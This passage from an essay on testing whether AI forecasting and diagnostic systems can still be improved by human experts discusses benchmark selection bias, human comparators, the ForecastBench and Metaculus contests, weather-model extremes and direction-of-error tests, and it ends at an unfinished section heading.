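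The benchmark can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, or whether people could have predicted which questions the models would miss. Five models get four tries each at every seed. If each of those 20 attempts had an independent 5% chance of failing, 64% of candidate seeds would have at least one failure and pass the filter by luck alone. Because the benchmark leaves out seeds that all five models always got right, someone who thinks models can't count objects in pictures might explain many of the failures and still be wrong about most counting questions.

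Choosing questions because models fail them also selects for bad answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an older benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, rejected any question that leading models could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its researchers reviewed closely had wrong or unphysical reference answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve got 107 of them wrong. A newer model judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those 107, but for only 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed.

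Known failures are still a good source of ideas. Testers should write down the pattern they suspect, then check it on new cases chosen without regard to how the system performed on them. Asking people to predict where the system will fail is a separate test, and its cases should be chosen the same way.

### Samples that don't match the population

A convenient sample can over-represent some kinds of case, even if nobody looks at the system's failures. In a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, came from one database of armed conflicts. An average over all the questions would mostly measure how well a system predicts conflict statistics.

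Whether this bias is positive or negative depends on which cases are over-represented. Correcting the earlier temperature model's coastal bias lowered its mean squared error by 0.8 when coastal towns made up 20% of cases. The same correction would lower it by 0.2 if they made up 5%, and by 2 if they made up 50%.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a more predictable bias, because newspapers report unusual events and leave out most of the cases where nothing happened. Unlikely events will be far too common among the questions, and a system's sensibly low probabilities for them will look too low. To avoid this, the testers can list the whole population of cases first and draw from it at random. If some groups need extra cases, the testers can sample them more heavily and then weight the results back to their true shares.

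### A specification for an invented test

An invented river agency wants to know whether its hydrologists can still improve on an AI system that forecasts water levels.

| Item | What the agency commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | The hydrologists can't predict the direction of the system's errors well enough to matter. |
| Population | All 60 of the agency's gauges on rivers without dams, on every day of 2027. A random draw picks four gauges each morning, giving 1,460 cases. |
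| Quantity | The highest level at the gauge from noon to noon the next day, in centimetres. The system reports its mean estimate. |
| System | One named model version, with fixed prompts and data feeds, averaging ten runs. An update ends the test, and a new version needs a new one. |
| People | The hydrologist on duty, with their usual tools, time and pay. |
| Information | Both sides get rainfall and gauge data up to 10:00 and all published forecasts. The system can't read the hydrologists' notes. |
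| Estimates and timing | The hydrologist records an estimate before seeing the system's, then proposes a correction in centimetres, which may be zero. Both sides lock everything by 11:00. |
| Outcomes | The gauge's automatic record. Two technicians who haven't seen the estimates rule on suspect readings. |
| Missing outcomes | Floods sometimes break gauges, so dropping these cases would remove many of the highest levels. A surveyor measures the high-water mark instead. |
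| Effects of the forecast | Nobody outside the test sees either side's estimates until the outcome is in. The agency issues flood warnings by its existing method. |
| Known failures | The agency lists the system's past mistakes separately. They don't affect the draw. |
| Scoring | Mean squared error. The agency will treat a gain of less than 2% from the hydrologists' corrections as negligible. The analysis groups cases from the same storm, because their errors are related. |
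| Changes | The agency dates and publishes this page before the first draw, and reports any later departure from it alongside the results. |

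## Choosing the human comparator

The river agency compares its system with whichever hydrologist is on duty. The agency could instead have chosen its best hydrologist, the median of the whole department, or a team that discusses each forecast. The same system could pass against some of these comparators and fail against others.

### Individuals, groups and markets

Suppose each of ten hydrologists has a mean squared error of 8, of which 2 comes from mistakes they all share and 6 from mistakes unrelated to anyone else's. Averaging their estimates leaves the shared 2 but cuts the 6 to 0.6, for a total of 2.6. A system with a mean squared error of 4 would be more accurate than any one hydrologist but less accurate than their average. Taking the median works in roughly the same way and is less affected by one wild estimate.

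Testers who want to compare the AI system with the best individual expert have to pick that person before the test. If ten equally skilled forecasters have independent luck, the top score will typically be about 1.5 standard errors better than average (a standard error is the usual size of the luck in one person's score). Testers who pick the top scorer afterwards will mistake this luck for skill. It's safer to choose the expert on earlier cases and score them on new ones.

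The median is a strong comparator for accuracy but can be a weak one for efficiency. For example, a hospital might use a model whose risk estimates for dialysis patients are 20 percentage points too high, and only one of its 20 doctors might know this. If the doctors propose corrections separately, the other 19 propose none, so the median correction is zero and the model seems to pass. The average correction is one point, which captures about a tenth of the possible gain. If the doctors talk first, the one who knows can explain the problem, and the team can propose the full 20-point correction.

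A market price combines the views of many people who lose money when they are wrong, so it's often hard to beat, but it isn't always the strongest comparator available. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared its forecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished; a Republican win would make them 0.108 and 0.130. This is weak evidence, because the results of races held on the same night are correlated, and the superforecasters and the market favoured different candidates in only one of the 16.

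Specialists aren't always more accurate than good generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. But groups with equal scores can know different things, so a team that includes both has a better chance of finding a system's errors.

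### Time, tools, pay and practice

The conditions people work under matter as much as who they are. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), members of the public had an hour to answer 20 questions, or three minutes per question, while superforecasters had nine days. Pay affects how hard people work, and a prize for the top scorer alone encourages them to gamble on extreme forecasts. Paying everyone by a proper scoring rule avoids this.

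Testers can easily overlook the experts' need for practice with the system. Go players who had studied the ring attack could predict errors in KataGo that professionals had missed through years of using it. Testers should therefore give the experts a set of the system's past estimates with the outcomes, and time to look for patterns. For each new question, the experts should record their own estimate first, so that testers have one the system hasn't influenced. They then need to see the system's estimate before they propose a correction.

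It is harder to decide whether the experts may use other AI systems. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Banning these tools would make the experts weaker than they are in practice. If testers allow them, all the corrections to the tested system might come from a second AI system rather than the experts. Testers can check this by also running the second system alone.

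### Why efficiency needs the strongest comparator

An accuracy claim is complete once it specifies which people the AI system is compared with. "More accurate than the average family doctor on these cases" is useful to a patient who would otherwise see an average family doctor, and it stays true even if some specialist does better.

An efficiency claim gives people a reason to stop looking for corrections, so the people most likely to find one should test it. Extra knowledge, time or tools can only add to C, the set of corrections people could propose, because people can always ignore the extra help. A system that is efficient relative to a strong group is therefore efficient relative to the same people with less help, but the reverse doesn't follow. Inefficiency carries over from weaker groups to stronger ones. If ordinary nurses can reliably correct a model, it is inefficient relative to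 them and to any team that includes them.

"Strongest" here means best at predicting the system's errors. The temperature expert who knew about the coast was a strong comparator despite being a poor forecaster. The people also have to be relevant to the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether its own nurses should keep adjusting a model's estimates can test just those nurses, as long as it doesn't claim that no nurse anywhere could improve the estimates.

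### The ForecastBench dispute

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has been the main subject of a public argument about comparators. Its human forecasts date from July 2024, when the institute surveyed 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters on 200 questions. The superforecasters had nine days. Each started alone with 20 random questions, and about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question got at least three forecasts from superforecasters, and eight on average, and the institute scores their median.

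Karger and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median, 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the model was about as accurate as one human comparator and clearly worse than the other. (These scores give equal weight to two types of question. "Market" questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and "dataset" questions come from records such as share prices. The superforecasters' 0.111 mentioned earlier counts all 498 forecasts equally.)

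The models have since changed many times, but the superforecasters' answers are still the original ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison depended entirely on the adjustment.

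For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model of how all the forecasters performed. In a simplified example, superforecasters score 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old AI model scores 0.13. On a harder set in 2026, the old model scores 0.17 and a new system scores 0.14. The superforecasters and the new system both beat the old model by 0.03, so the adjustment ranks them equally. This assumes that the superforecasters would have kept the same lead over the old model on the 2026 questions, and the only way to check is to have them forecast those questions.

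The gap kept shrinking, and in early 2026 Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put it at 0.017 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. On 2 July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander declared in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up. He relied partly on conversations with company founders who said their systems were making large profits on prediction markets.

The Forecasting Research Institute responded on 16 July with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading AI system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final number. The superforecasters were still top of the overall table, but the one-sided p-value for their lead over Cassi was 0.41. This means if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would show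 a lead at least this big about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi was the first system to rank above the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that it had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and that extrapolating from those answers gets less reliable with time. It also warned that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the evidence was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

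Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the institute compared improving machines with a snapshot of people "working largely alone", whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts. It also argues that many of the questions don't resemble what decision-makers ask. Even some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from sports databases. Good Judgment says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits that the sample is small.

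Good Judgment's main objection is correct, and the institute had already conceded most of it, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because governments and companies pay it for human forecasts. "Largely alone" is an exaggeration, because the superforecasters could talk for about half of the nine days. But they didn't update their forecasts afterwards, and the crowd was fairly small, with about eight answers per question. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose professionals had been beating AI systems "by a large margin". Six weeks later, Metaculus published a new result in which the margin had almost disappeared.

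*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, shows how little human data the market comparison uses. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, yet they count for half of the overall score. The superforecasters' published rating on these questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, on a scale where higher is better, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute rescales the ratings as the pool of questions changes, and the pool had become harder. Both the superforecasters and Cassi had a market price to start from, so comparing them does not show whether either added anything to it.

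Selection is also a problem on the AI side. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who pointed out that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. By August, Dominus had counted 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. On the other hand, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post thought it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. That objection is weaker for Cassi, which itself combines several models.

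The institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any results from it by early December. Good Judgment says that the results of another one-off round would also go out of date, and wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts. A continuing contest would better test superforecasters as they actually work. But even a one-off round would have people and current systems answer the same questions, which would remove the most doubtful step in the comparison.

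### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by running live contests between ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots. In spring 2026, the two teams shared 99 scored questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on 198 other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot qualify.

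For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score back into a ratio. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, the bots' typical probability for the actual outcome was 82% as high as the professionals'.

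| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval, or p-value | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 | 99.7% |

The summer result comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Metaculus published on 1 December. The change from spring to summer could easily be luck, but the improvement since mid-2025 is far too big to be luck. Whether about 100 questions are enough to tell apart two teams this close is a question of sample size.

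The professionals look better when compared with the bots as individuals than as a team. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, although the professional and bot teams scored nearly the same. In the summer, four professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

Averaging probably helped the bots more than the professionals. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, so each forecast reflected much of what the group knew, and taking the median added less. Adding more bots doesn't keep helping, though. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Someone who tested only that team would have concluded that the professionals were far ahead.

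The spring ranking also depends on whether scores are totalled or averaged. Metaculus ranks individuals by their total, which penalises bots that miss questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions, but just four professionals had a higher average score per question. The total is a reasonable choice because a high average on fewer questions is more likely to be luck, but "nine out of ten" makes the result sound more decisive than it is.

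In an open tournament, the human comparator is whoever enters. De Neufville notes that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, and compares such results to exhibition matches.

None of these contests tests efficiency, and a tie would be evidence against it. By the disagreement formula, an efficient system would lead by 0.01 in Brier score if the two sides typically differed by 10 percentage points. When two sides are equally accurate but disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than either, under both Brier scores and the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses. So if the professionals and the bots are level, each could improve by taking the other's forecasts into account.

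### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A medical study shows how much test conditions can change a headline result. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a paper in *Science* about MAI-DxO, which uses several simulated doctors to propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

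An earlier version of the study, from 2025, compared the system with 21 American and British generalist doctors. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the doctors couldn't use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They got 19.9% of their cases right, and the system got 85% right.

The *Science* version includes doctors who could look things up. A Korean news article, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), reports scores of 83% for the system, 22% for doctors without references and 36% for doctors with textbooks and web search. Its headline figure, that the system was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, is correct for doctors without references. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate, which is correct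 for doctors with references. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

박 also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were internists and generalists, whereas specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. The comparison is still informative for a patient who can only see a generalist, but it would be a poor basis for saying that the medical profession as a whole has nothing to add to the system's diagnoses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that this was a simulation, which can't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

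Even if the doctors had been specialists, these percentages wouldn't show whether the system is efficient. It missed about 52 of the 304 cases. Doctors who solve 36% of cases might have solved 19 of those, or none. To find out whether doctors could correct the system, Microsoft would have to show them the system's diagnoses and ask which ones they would change, before revealing the correct answers.

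### What to report about the people

Published guidance covers much of what readers need to know about a human comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its questions about human baselines apply more widely. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds steps to take before the test, including a pilot. Developers don't yet follow such advice consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard and found that many details appeared in only some of the reports and a few appeared in none.

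Following this guidance, testers should report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them
- what they could consult, and how much time they had
- every difference between the people's task and the system's, such as different questions, dates or information
- how the people scored, and why the testers chose a median or a best score if they used an average for the system
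- the plan they wrote before the test, what they learned from the pilot, and any ethical safeguards for the participants.

A test of efficiency also needs some details that matter less in a contest of accuracy:

- whether people saw the system's estimate, and whether they gave their own first
- how many of its past estimates and outcomes they had studied
- whether they could talk to one another, and how the testers turned several opinions into one correction
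- how their pay depended on the result
- which AI tools they used, and how well those tools did alone
- who might have known more but didn't take part, such as specialists or people on the spot.

When a human comparison isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. That may be enough to interpret a score, but earlier models' scores can't show what people can correct.

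## Asking experts which way the system will miss

The most direct test of epistemic efficiency is to show experts the system's estimates and ask which are too high and which are too low. If the system is efficient relative to these experts, their answers will carry no information about its errors.

### The protocol

After practising on the system's past estimates, the experts see each new case with the system's estimate and answer "too low", "too high" or "no view". If they pick a direction, they also say how confident they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. The testers lock the answers before anyone knows the outcome.

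The question has to be about the average error. Suppose nine in ten patients with some condition stay in hospital for 2 days, and the tenth stays for 22. The mean is 4 days. A system that always says 4 has an average error of zero, but an expert who always answers "too high" will be right for nine in ten patients. So testers should ask experts whether the average stay of many similar patients would be longer or shorter than the system's estimate.

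They should score the size of the error as well as its sign. The score is the signed error (outcome minus estimate) if the expert said "too low", the same error with its sign reversed if the expert said "too high", and zero for "no view". In the hospital example, "too high" scores 2 points for each of nine patients and loses 18 for the tenth, so it averages zero. This average is the product in the efficiency formula, with the expert's call as the correction.

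Testers can give confident calls more weight if they fix the weights beforehand. They can't check a single confidence rating, because one case shows only one error and not the average, but they can check whether confident calls score better than hesitant ones. They could also let the experts choose how much to stake on each call, which turns the test into betting against the system.

### The trap with probabilities

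An expert who knows nothing can call every 70% forecast "too low" and seem right 70% of the time, because the events usually happen. Evaluators therefore have to compare the expert's success rate on these forecasts with 70%, not 50%.

Suppose an expert says "too low" about 200 forecasts of 70%. If the system is efficient, about 140 of the events should happen, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 6.5. If 156 happen, the surplus of 16 gives z = 16 / 6.5, or about 2.5. Luck alone would produce a surplus this large less than 1% of the time. A tester who compared the results with a coin toss would expect only 100 events, so an expert who knew nothing and got exactly 140 would score z = 5.7.

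The 156 events are 78% of the total, so the average signed error is +0.08. Raising these forecasts to 78% would have improved their Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064.

Real forecasts vary, so testers need a version that allows a different probability p for each case. With c = +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "no view", it is

**z = Σ c · (y − p) / √( Σ c² · p · (1 − p) )**

For example, an expert says "too low" about 100 forecasts of 70%, and 76 of the events happen. The expert also says "too high" about 50 forecasts of 20%, and 6 of the events happen. The total is 6 + 4 = 10, the standard deviation is √(21 + 8) = 5.4, and z is about 1.9. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so it overstates the evidence when many cases share a cause.

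It also shows why experts need a "no view" option. Suppose an expert recognises 40 cases out of 200 in which a 70% forecast should be 90%. If 36 of those events happen and the expert gives no view on the rest, z is about 2.8. If the expert has to guess on the other 160, the guesses add noise but no information, and the expected z falls to about 1.2.

A good score doesn't always come from expertise. If events the system gives a 70% chance happen 78% of the time overall, anyone with the records could find the bias. To see whether the expert knows something about particular cases, testers can compare the 70% forecasts the expert called too low with those on which the expert had no view.

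### Regressions that find general bias

Economists have a standard test for bias that doesn't need any experts. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, named after the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, who proposed it in 1969, fits a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts:

**y = a + b · f + error**

For efficient forecasts, a is 0 and b is 1, so the line leaves each forecast unchanged. The earlier system, which forecasts 90% or 10% when the true frequencies are 80% and 20%, has a = 0.125 and b = 0.75, so its line turns 90% into 80% and 10% into 20%. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, as the raw forecasts of Bridgewater's system were.

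Passing this test only rules out straight-line biases that someone could find from the forecasts alone. A second regression looks for errors that depend on other facts people knew beforehand:

**y − f = a + b₁ · x₁ + b₂ · x₂ + … + error**

Here efficiency means every coefficient is zero. In the nurses' example, where patients who lived alone returned more often, x₁ is 1 for a patient living alone and 0 otherwise, and the regression gives a = −0.3 and b₁ = 0.6. Nordhaus tested economic forecasts in a similar way, using past revisions as the known fact. If testers try enough facts, some will match the errors by chance, so they should fit the regression on one period and check it on another.

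Weather forecasters do this routinely. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physics-based *ensemble*, a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions and whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, fitted a correction to this ensemble's temperature forecasts from 2018 and 2019. For each place and lead time, the correction adjusted the mean using the ensemble's own mean and the day of the year, and it adjusted the spread. It improved the three-day forecasts for 2022 by 14% on a standard score for probability distributions. The raw ensemble was therefore not efficient relative to anyone who could fit a regression to two years of records.

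The regression has to predict outcomes from forecasts, not the other way round. Suppose efficient temperature forecasts have a variance of 12 and their errors a variance of 4, so outcomes have a variance of 16. Predicting outcomes from forecasts gives a slope of 1, as it should. Predicting forecasts from outcomes gives a slope of 12/16 = 0.75, so the forecasts will be about 2 degrees too low on days that turn out 8 degrees hotter than average, and about 2 degrees too high on days that turn out 8 degrees colder. Forecasters couldn't have used this pattern to improve the forecasts, because they didn't know the outcomes in advance.

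### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported much the same pattern in AI weather models. It compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each give a single forecast for every place and time, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics simulation. A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, although a single heatwave can produce many of them.

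Across all weather, the AI models had little bias and mostly beat HRES. But for record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts were too low for record heat and wind and too high for record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble predicting values more extreme than those in their training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

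Forecasters have to make their call before they know whether a record will fall, so this does not justify calling the AI models too low in record heat. Suppose that, given everything anyone knows today, tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 39.5. The best single forecast under squared error is the mean, 39. If the record falls, the outcome averages 41, and the forecast looks 2 degrees too low. On days above 41, it looks 3 degrees too low. But adding 2 degrees to the forecast would raise its mean squared error from 5 to 9, because the record falls only half the time.

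*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. Even an ideal mean forecast is too low, on average, for outcomes selected for being high, and raising the cutoff never narrows the gap. In terms of the efficiency hypothesis, "add 2 degrees if the record falls" isn't in C, the set of corrections people could propose beforehand. The example also shows why a mean forecast can predict too few records, as the AI models did. A forecast of 39 never predicts a record, even though half of the days with that forecast break it.

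Selection explains why the AI models underpredicted record temperatures, but not why HRES did better. In the example, a single simulation that landed at random on one of the four temperatures would also average 39 on record days, but its mean squared error on those days would be 10, compared with 5 for the mean forecast.

Part of the answer is that HRES predicts heat records too often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on 2022 data. Zhongwei Zhang also led the April study.

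| Model | Heat records it missed | Its heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

A score that covers only observed records counts misses but ignores false alarms. Biegert and colleagues also found HRES generally ahead on such a score, but considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times on a score that includes false alarms. The second score isn't neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. They found that the four models contained roughly similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration.

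People can act on the false alarms because they can see the forecast when they judge which way it will miss. Someone who answered "too high" every time HRES forecast a heat record in 2022 would have been right at least 65% of the time. Selecting cases by the forecast therefore gives a usable direction. Here, selecting by observed records would have suggested the opposite one.

The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice in scoring the main AI models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather used to train those models, and HRES against the European Centre's own operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored 2020 forecasts against both datasets, on a coarser grid. In two-day forecasts of heat records in ERA5, GraphCast's typical error was 1.4 degrees and HRES's was 2.3 when both were scored against ERA5. When both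 were scored against the European Centre's analysis, GraphCast's error was still 1.4 degrees, but HRES's fell to 0.9. For wind records, HRES did better against both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the selection problem. They checked cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still did better. When Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check, which models did better on heat again depended on the reference data, and the AI models did better on wind when judged against ERA5. So the AI models may have a real weakness in forecasting wind, but the evidence for a general inability to forecast records is weak.

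### Models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI models produce ensembles, so testers can check the probability the models give to a record every day, including days when no record falls. Wessel and colleagues tested two models from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the models' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every simulation in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

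Heat records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. A forecaster who said those probabilities were too low as a group would have been right, and could have said so without knowing which records would fall. For WeatherNext 2 the ratio was 0.97, which leaves little to correct on average. The regression fitted on 2018 and 2019 raised the physics-based ensemble's probabilities too far, so records happened only 0.72 times as often as the corrected forecasts implied. The correction still improved the Brier score for records by 14%.

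These results also depend partly on the reference data. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble sometimes beat both AI models on record heat, but against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that all four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics-based one on heat records. Results for wind were more mixed, and a small version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead.

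Tropical cyclone winds also remain a problem for AI forecasts. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately. They had selected storms whose winds eventually reached at least 64 knots, so we should expect any forecaster to underestimate them somewhat. This selection doesn't easily explain why WeatherNext 2 did worse than the physics-based ensemble on the same storms, so peak wind is a promising subject for a direction test.

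None of these papers had human forecasters predict the direction of the errors. A suitable test would take every case in which the AI model forecasts a temperature within, say, 2 degrees of the record, and ask forecasters that day whether the model's forecast will prove too high or too low. The testers would then score every prediction, whether or not the temperature broke the record.

### Predicting whether a system will fail

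People can often tell that a system is likely to make a mistake without knowing which way. An estate agent may expect a pricing model to do badly on a converted windmill but have no idea whether its estimate will be too high or too low. The model can still be efficient relative to the agent. Knowing where large errors are likely helps people decide which cases to check, but not how to correct the estimates. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) trained a program to predict where language models are likely to make mistakes.

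Predicting that a system will fail does give the direction of its error when the system states how likely its answer is to be right. The stated confidence is the estimate, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers, and experts pick out 40 that they think deserve less. If the 90% is accurate for those 40, about 36 should be right, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If only 24 are right, the experts have shown that the confidence was too high for those answers. They may still not know the right answers. But if each question has only two options, and the experts can pick out questions that the model gets wrong more than half the time, they can improve its accuracy by choosing the other option on those questions.

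The experiments so far mostly concern people's beliefs about whether a model will succeed or fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked members of the public how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for an updated estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task, from academic subjects to reasoning puzzles.

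For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and trained a program to predict when they would. They used it to work out which questions people would trust various models with after a short interaction. When mistakes mattered a lot, larger models could do worse on the questions people would give them, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The researchers give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A person who sees it solve multivariable problems will probably trust it with single-variable ones.

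This is evidence that the public is bad at guessing where a language model will fail after seeing very little of its work. It is weaker evidence about experts who have studied hundreds of a model's past answers, as the direction protocol requires. The models in the study are also now old.

Experts did better on a different task in *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own ratings were a poorer guide to their accuracy. This suggests that lowering the models' stated confidence on questions the experts consider hard could improve it, though the ratings wouldn't show which way a predicted result was wrong.

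Inferring people's expectations from how much they use a system is risky. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an AI tool made its errors on either easier or harder tasks. This affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. Testers should therefore ask for predictions directly, and the predictions need to be about a real system's errors. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) scripted an AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. This is a sensible way to study how trust carries over from one task to the next, but it can't show whether people can foresee a real model's mistakes.

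People can also be confident about the direction of a model's error and be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw an AI model's predictions about whether someone was lying and tended to wrongly reject its confident accusations. Those who thought they were better than the model at spotting lies tended to move further from its predictions, with a correlation of 0.34. In a direction test, the same people might have confidently answered "too high", and their scores would have shown that the model's estimates were more accurate without their corrections.

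## Combining expert forecasts with the system's

In a direction test, experts criticise the system's estimates. Testers can also use forecasts that experts made without seeing those estimates. If some mixture of the two sets of forecasts is more accurate than the system alone, the experts' forecasts contain information that the system missed or misused. Economists call this a test of *forecast encompassing*. One forecast encompasses another when the best mixture of the two gives the second no weight. Testers can run the test on any archive in which people and a system forecast the same cases at the same time, so they don't have to collect new forecasts.

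### The combination weight

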